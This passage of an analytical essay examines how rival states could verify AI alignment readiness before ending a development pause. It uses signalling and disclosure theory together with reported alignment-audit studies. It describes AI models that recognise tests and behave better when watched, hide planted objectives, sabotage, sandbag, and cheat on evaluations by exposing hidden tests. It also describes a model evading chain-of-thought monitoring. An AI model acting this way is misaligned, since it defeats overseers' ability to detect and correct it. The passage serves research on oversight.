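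The eager state could also coach its models, training them to pass the test without improving its alignment methods. If coaching raises the unready pass rate from 20% to 60%, the rival's estimate after a pass is 6.3% and it refuses. Coaching can therefore hurt a state whose methods are ready, because its pass no longer persuades the rival. Even without proof of coaching, the rival will refuse if it believes that more than about 51% of unready states would pass. A reluctant state could try to persuade a neutral panel of the same thing.

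Much of the argument over a test would therefore be about how often an unready state passes it. To estimate that rate, researchers need models with known flaws.

### Four kinds of evidence

Developers currently have four main kinds of evidence about alignment. The most common is the behavioural test. Testers put a model in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. The result covers only the situations they tried, so an eager state can choose ones that its models handle well, and a reluctant state can always name one that nobody has tested. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can make them behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study done with OpenAI, reports that during one OpenAI training run without any safety training, the share of samples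 in which the model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

An alignment audit is a more open-ended search for faults, by people, AI systems or both. An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is sound, because the auditors may have missed a fault. Interpretability researchers look at the calculations inside a model for signs of faults that don't show in its answers. These signs are usually hard to read, so two experts can disagree about what they mean.

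A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It draws on the other kinds of evidence, so any errors in that evidence carry over. For example, Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company cites the company's own alignment audits as evidence that sabotage is unlikely.

A safety case can also count the same evidence twice. If a state passes two tests like the one above and their errors are independent, the estimated risk falls to 2.5%. But if every flawed model that passes the first test would also pass the second, the second pass adds no evidence and the risk is still 3.9%. The eager state would want to treat the tests as independent, while its rival would want to treat them as duplicates. Each could hold its position honestly, since the only way to settle the question is to try the tests on flawed models.

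### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest precedent for rivals testing each other's models is an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

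*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models with two of Anthropic's own. An AI agent based on Claude, Anthropic's model, invented situations and played the users in them. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns with each model. Claude then scored the transcripts, in most cases without being told which model it was judging.

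Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Except for o3, every model, including Anthropic's, showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at keeping to their developers' instructions when users tried to talk them out of it, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more things up. Which models are better aligned depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer, and two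 governments could easily disagree about that.

Neither company simply found fault with its competitor, which is encouraging. But the models were already on the market, and no important decision depended on the results. Both companies also volunteered, and they exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Two states disputing whether to end a pause would have much more reason to slant their findings.

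The exercise also produced several errors that a state could have used to reject a bad result. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software built for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to use tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. Bowman and colleagues think the problem mattered most in their complicated tests of deception and self-preservation, for which they don't report scores. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude did about as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

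Each company's tests also reflected the weaknesses of its own models. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had developed by attacking particular models. This could have made Claude look better than it was, because Claude may have different weaknesses. Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around known problems with Claude. A state that wrote the tests for a pause might therefore miss its rival's faults without intending to, and a state that did badly on its rival's tests could reasonably call them unfair.

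Neither company claimed the comparison was exact. Anthropic's researchers were unsure how many faults they had missed and how many of those they found would matter in real use. In a dispute over a readiness claim, a state reluctant to end the pause would point to the faults that might have been missed, while a state eager to end it would point to the doubt about whether the known faults matter.

### Audits for planted flaws

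An *auditing game* gives a rough estimate of how often a flawed model would pass an audit. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can check whether the auditors were right.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in the way its training scored it. The organisers had also trained the model not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

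Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings found it 42% of the time (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried the method on a larger scale, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model, in some runs with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

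With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the suspect model's flaw in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second AI model write many different openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. On average across the tools, the investigator identified the flaw in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest group had learned its behaviour from examples instead of written descriptions, and had gone through a tougher form of training against confession.

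Those rates can be put into the example. Suppose an unready state passes whenever the investigator misses its model's flaw, and a ready state always passes. With the easiest group, the unready pass rate is 48.7%, the estimated risk after a pass is 5.2%, and the rival consents. With the hardest group, the pass rate is 77.8%, the risk is 6.4%, and it refuses. The rival would have to know how its opponent had trained the model before it knew what a pass was worth. (This treats a planted quirk as if it were a failure of alignment, which is a big simplification.)

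The real rates could be better or worse. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make a planted flaw easier to find than one that develops by itself. But their investigator was a small model, and better auditors would probably find more. Every model in the collection had a planted flaw, so the experiment measures how often auditors miss a real problem but not how often they raise a false alarm about a sound model.

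*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller game that did include harmless models, mixing two of them with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were which. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

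The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to do damage, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The human auditor found it by reading the worst transcripts. A government that received only the average scores could therefore have unknowingly passed on a false assurance.

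One of the harmless models caused trouble too, by giving a clearly false report when asked to monitor another system. The auditor found no other clear cases and didn't conclude that the model was a saboteur, but a state that wanted to prolong a pause could have quoted that one transcript accurately.

These saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the game was fairly easy. In another 2025 game, which Sheshadri and colleagues mention, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming on tests.

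### Looking inside a model

Access to a model's inner workings sometimes helps to expose hidden flaws. Interpretability tools, together with software for searching the training data, were key to the success of Anthropic's agents in the hidden-objective game. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed this only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that sorts the model's internal activity into recognisable topics.

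But two methods that didn't look inside the model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs in the same case. Across the whole collection, the best interpretability tools did worse than the best prompt-based methods. On models with the tougher training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than with no extra tool. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but didn't understand it. For example, one model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

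One steering tool lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A confession obtained this way might be entirely false, but it would still be useful to a reluctant state.

Monitors can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This is much easier than interpreting its internal activity, but it helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

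It became less certain in September 2026 that tests could expose a false claim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's more detailed report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

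OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The most straightforward explanation is that Astra behaves better, which OpenAI's other alignment tests support, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning may also give monitors less to flag. A rival could therefore accept every figure OpenAI published and still doubt how much alignment had improved. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways to audit models without relying on their chains of thought. It adds that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

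Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several outside experts were more worried about later models, fearing that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. The danger for a pause is that a state could adopt such a design because it was cheaper or faster, and thereby remove some of the evidence its rival would need.

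### Three scores from the same runs

Even when everyone can see what a model did, the test result depends on how they score it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme example. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measures capability, not alignment, but the same difficulty could arise in tests of alignment.

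Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
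| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. One reason is that few of its tasks are long. Only 5 of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

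Suppose a treaty allowed only models with a time horizon below 24 hours. The state that owned Sol would quote 11.3 hours and its rival would quote 270 hours, and both figures would be real. Agreeing in advance to use METR's standard method would prevent that dispute, but the method might give the wrong answer. It counts cheating on a task as failure, which can understate what a model can do, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

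METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review did not change any findings. A rival government would probably give such a judgement less weight than METR's readers did.

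### A false claim need not be a lie

Unlike the used-car seller, an AI developer may not know whether its own product is sound, because training meant to remove bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Apollo Research points out that the two outcomes look the same from outside, since the visible bad behaviour stops either way.

Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop was a real improvement, because o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being tested.

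They also gave a version of o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then applied the same training. Afterward the model mostly stopped showing the goal, but testers who pushed harder could still bring it out in some cases. A developer that hadn't planted the goal wouldn't have known to look for it, so its government could have announced in good faith that the model was sound.

Further training can also undo some of the improvement. After more training on other skills, such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This rate is still low, but the end of a pause would permit much more training, so a state could pass every test before resuming and become unready afterwards.

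Fewer visible faults could be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model behaved better or was only hiding its faults better would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

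This makes a perfect test record hard to interpret. An eager state would present it as proof of success, while a reluctant one could argue, with some support from METR, that it might be evidence of concealment. But no result could satisfy a reluctant state that treated both faults and their absence as reasons to refuse, so its objection is reasonable only if it can name a result that would change its mind.

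Uncertainty also weakens penalties for lying, because fear of exposure can't deter a mistake that the government doesn't know it is making.

### When a state designs its own test

Even an honest test with a fully published result can favour the state that designs it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out thinking the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge will convict if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate and must report the full outcome.

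An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and, on average, 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

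The eager state in the example can do the same. To win consent, it has to bring the rival's estimate of the risk down to 5.9%, which requires a probability of readiness of about 70%. If every ready state passes its test, the largest share $b$ of unready states that can also pass is given by

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4b} \approx 0.70$$

which makes $b$ about 64%. This table compares such a test with others. The last two columns give each state's average gain, in the same units as before.

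| Test | Ready states that pass | Unready states that pass | Chance that the rival consents | Eager state's gain | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Imperfect test from the first example | 80% | 20% | 56% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Designed by the eager state | 100% | 64% | 86% | 12.1 | 0 |

The eager state does better with its own test than with a perfect one. The rival consents much more often but gains nothing on average, because the losses from unready restarts cancel out the gains from ready ones. This happens without anyone lying to the rival or hiding a result. The rival would have done better with the imperfect test, even though a fifth of ready states fail it.

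A test can pass dangerous models without looking suspicious if it catches crude failures but misses well-hidden ones. For example, auditors who could recognise open sabotage but not concealed sabotage would pass nearly all sound models, along with many dangerous ones. The test's designers might even believe it was the best available.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender knows no more than the receiver when it chooses the test. This assumption fits a developer that is unsure about its own models, but not a government that secretly knows its methods are unready. Such a government might reveal this by choosing an easy test, but only if ready states usually chose harder ones. A ready state would have little reason to choose a harder test if it might fail by bad luck.

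The eager state also has to know its rival's threshold. If the threshold were 5% instead of 5.9%, a test that 64% of unready states could pass would not win the rival's consent, and the eager state would have to reduce that share to 45%. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who particularly dislikes convicting innocent people, and finds that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how strong that dislike is. A rival that kept its threshold secret could therefore push the eager state towards a stricter test.

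The model also assumes that nobody can distort the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption by modelling an official body that sometimes publishes whatever the sender wants. If the eager state has a 10% chance of dictating its testers' report, a test that 64% of unready states pass no longer wins the rival's consent. The state has to choose a test that no more than about 60% would pass. If the chance of dictating the report is above 64%, even a perfect test can't persuade the rival, because too many unready states would receive a pass whatever the testers found.

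## Can disclosure settle a dispute between two interested states?

A government that wants to end a pause can choose which results to disclose as well as which tests to run. Its laboratories will hold many results that nobody outside has seen. Economists call evidence *hard* when its owner can withhold it but cannot forge it. An unedited record of a test that the rival could repeat would come close to meeting this definition. In theory, a state that is free to withhold its hard evidence will still disclose nearly all of it.

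### When silence counts as bad news

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom imagines a salesman who earns a commission and has data about the quality of his product. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it. Milgrom shows that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer, and credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same proof.

Suppose a state's alignment methods have a readiness level from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the state earns points equal to the level its rival infers. If every state stayed silent, the rival would infer the average, 3. States at levels 4 and 5 would do better by proving their level, so they disclose. Only states at levels 1 to 3 then stay silent, and their average is 2, so a state at level 3 discloses as well. The average among silent states is then 1.5, so a state at level 2 discloses too. Only a state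 at level 1 gains nothing by disclosing.

Economists call this process *unraveling*, and vague reports don't stop it. If a state proves only that it has reached at least level 3, its rival will assume it is exactly at level 3, since a state at level 4 would have proved more.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst piece reported. Similarly, a government that received 20 excellent test results out of 1,000 should assume that the other 980 are no better than the worst of the 20, but it can do this only if it knows that the other tests exist.

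### Why a ready state might stay silent

Unraveling may stop early if states lose a lot by disclosing. Suppose that a state loses 1.2 points when it proves its level, because doing so reveals secrets. States at levels 4 and 5 still disclose, and keep 2.8 and 3.8 points. States at levels 1 to 3 stay silent, and each gets the average of those levels, which is 2 points. Even a state at level 3 does better by staying silent, since it would keep only 1.8 points if it disclosed.

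This outcome depends partly on what the rival expects. If the rival took silence to mean 1.5, the level 3 state would disclose, and 1.5 would then be the correct average for states at the two levels that remain silent. Either reading of silence can therefore lead states to act in a way that makes it correct.

The best alignment methods might also be the ones states least want to reveal, since demonstrating them can expose a model's capabilities. Suppose five states are at levels 1 to 5 of alignment progress, and the state at level 5 can prove its readiness only by revealing a secret it will never give up. It stays silent. The states at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, because a rival that can't tell the silent states apart would place each of them at their average level, about 2.7. The states at levels 3 and 4 disclose because they are above that average. A rival that assumed every silent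 state was unready would be wrong about the most advanced one.

A state may also have no evidence to show. Nobody yet has a comprehensive test of alignment, so a government could truthfully say its results were inconclusive. If half of all states lack evidence, and the rival can't tell which, silence is worth about 2.6 points. States at levels 1 and 2 that do have evidence will therefore hide it, even though disclosure is free. About 71% of silent states then have no evidence.

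Milgrom states that his result requires a buyer who can detect concealment. The buyer must be able to verify both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." Inspectors might be able to check that a test result is genuine, but checking that a laboratory had no other results would be much harder.

The rival also has to know whether a silent state wants to look ready or unready. A state might want to look unready to hide its capabilities or prolong a pause that benefits it. If the rival thinks both motives are equally likely, it rates a silent state at 3 points and learns nothing from the silence. A state that wants to look ready discloses at levels 4 and 5, while one that wants to look unready discloses at levels 1 and 2. The rest can stay silent, including unready states that want to resume and ready states that don't.

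### How people read silence

People in experiments don't fully follow Milgrom's reasoning either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which an informed sender could disclose or withhold the truth. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information.

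The five-level example shows how this kind of credulity encourages concealment. If a rival treats silence as level 2.2 when disclosure is free, a state at level 2 has a reason to stay silent, as does a state at level 1. Their true average is 1.5, so the rival overestimates silent states by 0.7 points on average. The rival might correct this mistake if it later learned the true level each time, but a pause could provide little such feedback. AI development may resume only a few times, and a restart with unready methods could go well by luck.

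Governments employ analysts to think about concealment, so they would probably be more sceptical than most participants. They could also be too sceptical, as they were when they mistook gaps in Iraq's records for concealment.

A column on the economics site VoxEU about the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. A pause agreement could do something similar by listing the results that each state must report and treating a blank as a failure. But this rule would be unfair to a state that couldn't run one of the listed tests, and a reluctant state might propose tests because the other state couldn't run them.

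### What a rival learns from an inspection

The 1.2-point loss in the example represents a problem that has obstructed arms control for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to defeat. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

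Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and $\tau$ the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let $S$ be the most the deal can offer in return for compliance, $G$ what new weapons would be worth to the cheat, and $k$ the cost of the attempt. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, and assuming that the monitor relies on its own intelligence, the state complies if

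$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the illustrative values $\lambda = 0.2$, $S = 10$, $G = 40$ and $k = 1$, the expected gain is 7. If spies and satellites detect 30% of attempts, the expected loss is 4.4, so the state cheats. The detection rate would have to rise to about 63% to deter it. Inspections might achieve that, but if any inspection good enough to detect more than half of attempts would also teach the monitor enough to make an attack worthwhile, no amount of inspection can make the deal safe for both sides.

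Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what it learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was fairly small.

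In an AI pause, the cap on training is easier to verify than alignment progress, because inspectors can count large clusters of chips without learning how anyone's models work. To judge alignment, they have to study the models, the training methods and the failures, which are also what a competitor would most like to see.

Alignment evidence is hard to separate from useful secrets because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A method that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more reliably could also make it a better military planner. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, adds that monitoring can reveal targets. Revealing them would matter less under Plan A, which deliberately places each side's data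 centres where the other can destroy them.

### When both sides hold evidence

A reluctant state could have evidence too, perhaps because its scientists have studied the eager state's published models. Lawyers often assume that a contest between two biased parties will bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether this is true when the decision-maker can verify the evidence.

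"Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a decision-maker who understands the issues, the parties' motives and what silence implies may not need competition between the parties, because a single party will disclose everything. If the decision-maker lacks that understanding, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

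A neutral panel could assume a readiness level of 3 unless someone proves otherwise. If both states know the true level and can prove it, the eager state will show its proof when the level is 4, and the reluctant state will do so when it is 2. The panel needs only to understand the proof to reach the right answer. It doesn't have to know what either state wants or interpret a state's silence.

Disclosure stops working if only the eager state knows that the true level is 2. It has no reason to volunteer the evidence, and the reluctant state can't produce it, so a trusting panel will continue to assume level 3. A real dispute could easily look like this, because each government would know much more about its own laboratories' unreleased models than about its rival's. The two states don't need identical evidence, but for each important fact, someone who would gain from revealing it must be able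 to prove it.

The two states' interests might also stop being opposed. A pause that harms both governments can make each willing to resume at a risk it would previously have refused. Neither would then want to disclose a serious flaw, so agreement between their delegations would be weak evidence of safety. A panel would have to hear from someone who still wanted the pause, such as another government or independent scientists.

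*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* deals with evidence that nobody can forge. If a state can falsify results with reasonable effort, the panel may receive two conflicting reports and not know which to believe. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers an organisation whose members can fabricate data by diverting resources from useful work. It finds that having the decision-maker consult people with opposed interests one after the other, in public, is efficient, robust to collusion and as simple as possible. This would be a sensible format for hearings on resumption, although a government has far more resources for fabricating evidence than a manager does.

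All of this needs a judge who isn't one of the parties, because a reluctant state with a veto would be judging evidence that it may not want to accept. Disclosure also can't remove differences in risk tolerance. If the two states from the earlier examples published everything and agreed that the risk was 10%, they would still disagree about resuming, because 10% lies between their thresholds.

### Objections that others can reproduce

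A reluctant state that only says its rival's models are unsafe gives a panel no reason to change its estimate, because the state would say this whether or not it was true. It can make a stronger case by handing over the exact model version, prompts, settings and scoring rule, so that a third party can run the same test. Because a model may respond differently each time, the state should also report how often the failure occurs, for example in 30 of 1,000 runs.

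When a reluctant state can make objections of this kind, its silence can also be informative. In the running example, methods are 60% likely to be ready, and resumption carries a 2% risk if they are and a 15% risk if they aren't, for an average of 7.2%. Suppose the panel permits resumption if it estimates the risk at no more than 5.9%, and the reluctant state searches for a reproducible failure that only unready models show. If the search would find such a failure in more than about 36% of unready models, an unsuccessful search brings the panel's estimate below the limit. The panel can take that result seriously because the reluctant state wanted to find a failure.

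Current methods fall above and below that figure. In an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator found planted flaws in about 51% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22% with the hardest.

But a reluctant state would then have a reason not to search hard, since an unsuccessful search would help its rival. It could look briefly and complain that it had too little access. The panel would have to know how much access the state received and how it used that access before drawing any conclusion from the state's silence.

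A reproducible failure can still mislead the panel about how dangerous a model is. If the reluctant state can find some failure in 90% of ready models and in every unready one, a successful search raises the estimated risk only from 7.2% to 7.5%. Searching for failures is useful when they are rare in ready models. Otherwise, the two sides can exchange accurate evidence for years without getting closer to an answer. An eager state could likewise mislead the panel with thousands of tests that almost any model would pass.

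Publishing a failure also lets the eager state train its model to pass that one test without fixing the cause. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar "disclosure dilemma" in arms control, where revealing how a state was caught cheating can make the next violation harder to detect. A reluctant state with a good test might therefore give it to the panel in secret. The eager state would reasonably object that it couldn't check whether the test was fair.

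### Publishing the research itself

Plan A proposes a more radical answer to selective disclosure, which the AI Futures Project calls *total research transparency*. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez's 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, companies would publish the activity of their frontier training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private and model weights would stay secret. Each country would regulate its own companies, but every other country could see what those companies were doing.

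A METR employee, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, sums up the idea roughly as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment any AI researcher can run. Outsiders wouldn't have to rely on a laboratory to choose what evidence they see. This would satisfy much of Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect concealment, at least inside the declared data centres.

METR's recent work shows how far current practice is from disclosure that could settle a dispute between states. To assess the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, METR had to write its questions in advance, and each needed an obvious connection to that risk. It couldn't ask for a detailed account of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss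 the material. A friend of a METR employee compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered that they did not use designs that let models think in something other than readable language. Such an answer covers only the models in use at the time, not later ones that might take Astra's looped design further.

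Publication might also preserve some of the evidence that a rival needs. A company that makes its models' reasoning unreadable may gain an advantage over its competitors. If it had to publish the technique at once, they could copy it, so the company would have less reason to give up readable reasoning.

The proposal also relies on people with opposed interests to look for mistakes. A company has the expertise and the motive to point out when a competitor is breaking the rules. But the AI Futures Project notes that companies would remain biased against regulation of the whole industry. They might expose one another's faults and still all describe the risk of resuming development as low. The project wants the research to be public partly so that academics and other outsiders can criticise it too.

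Publication may lead laboratories to avoid tests that could make them look bad. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and says total transparency could encourage "safety theater". A company that can't hide a test's result can decide not to run the test, and then it really has no evidence to disclose. But the rival state could see from the published record that nobody had run the test, and outsiders could run it themselves.

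The larger drawback of disclosure is the loss of secrets. The METR employee thinks total research transparency would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and would require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that China will find a deal attractive because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States could therefore lose much more than China from the same disclosure, so its reluctance to disclose wouldn't be good evidence that its methods were unready.

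Published algorithms could also help a secret project that ran on hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. It estimates 47% under *filtered transparency*, in which researchers work inside a secure area, auditors from both countries can see what they do, and only approved reports come out. The estimate falls to 14% if researchers must also stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside. The group calls these very rough guesses and says its members aren't security experts.

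Suppose that in the unraveling example, states can choose whether to disclose, and the 1.2-point loss shrinks proportionally as fewer algorithms leak. Filtered transparency would reduce the loss to about 0.84 points, low enough for a state at level 3 to disclose. The strictest option would reduce it to 0.25, and a state at level 2 would disclose as well. More states would therefore show their evidence, but fewer people could check it. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about poor regulation than about secret projects. The METR employee expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

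A state could publish everything it knew about its models and still be wrong about them, because they might have flaws that nobody had found, such as the concealed misalignment that worries Kokotajlo. More people would be looking for such flaws under Plan A, but they could still miss some.

The two countries would also have to decide who discloses first. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. Beijing could similarly argue that American companies should open their research records first because they train the most capable models. This argument has some merit, since the most capable models are probably the most dangerous. But the Chinese government would also have a selfish reason to ask, because its laboratories could use what the Americans published.

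If American companies disclosed first and Chinese ones then disclosed little, the unraveling argument would suggest that China was hiding something. Beijing could reply that its laboratories had nothing comparable to show. Americans who already suspect a hidden Chinese AGI programme would be unlikely to believe this, and the American companies would have given up secrets they could not take back.

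## Which costly signals could tell a ready state from an unready one?

A state that can't prove its methods are ready may still be able to back its claim with an action that an unready state wouldn't want to copy. The owner of the sound used car did this by promising to pay for repairs. An unready state must lose more by sending the signal than it would gain by being believed, while a ready state must lose less than it would gain. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one.

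### How large the cost has to be

In the running example, the eager state gains 20 units if resumption goes well and loses 80 in a catastrophe. Resuming is therefore worth 18 units to it if its methods are ready (a 2% risk of catastrophe) and 5 if they aren't (a 15% risk). Suppose its rival will consent only after the state permanently gives up something worth $m$ units. A ready state will agree if $m$ is below 18, and an unready one only if $m$ is below 5. If $m$ is between 5 and 18, only a ready state will make the sacrifice, so the rival can believe a state that does.

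The signal works because an unready state fears a catastrophe. Some governments might not, perhaps because ministers expect to have left office by then or don't believe the warnings. If a government ignores the 80 units it could lose, resuming is worth $0.98 \times 20 = 19.6$ units to it when ready and $0.85 \times 20 = 17$ when unready. To show that it is ready, such a government would have to give up more than 17 units, about 87% of what it would gain by resuming. A rival that didn't know whether a government worried about catastrophe would also have to demand more than 17 units, which would leave a ready state that did worry with less than one of its 18 units.

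Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes a similar dilemma for AI companies. They can send some signals without changing their behaviour much, but costly signals might leave them unable to compete.

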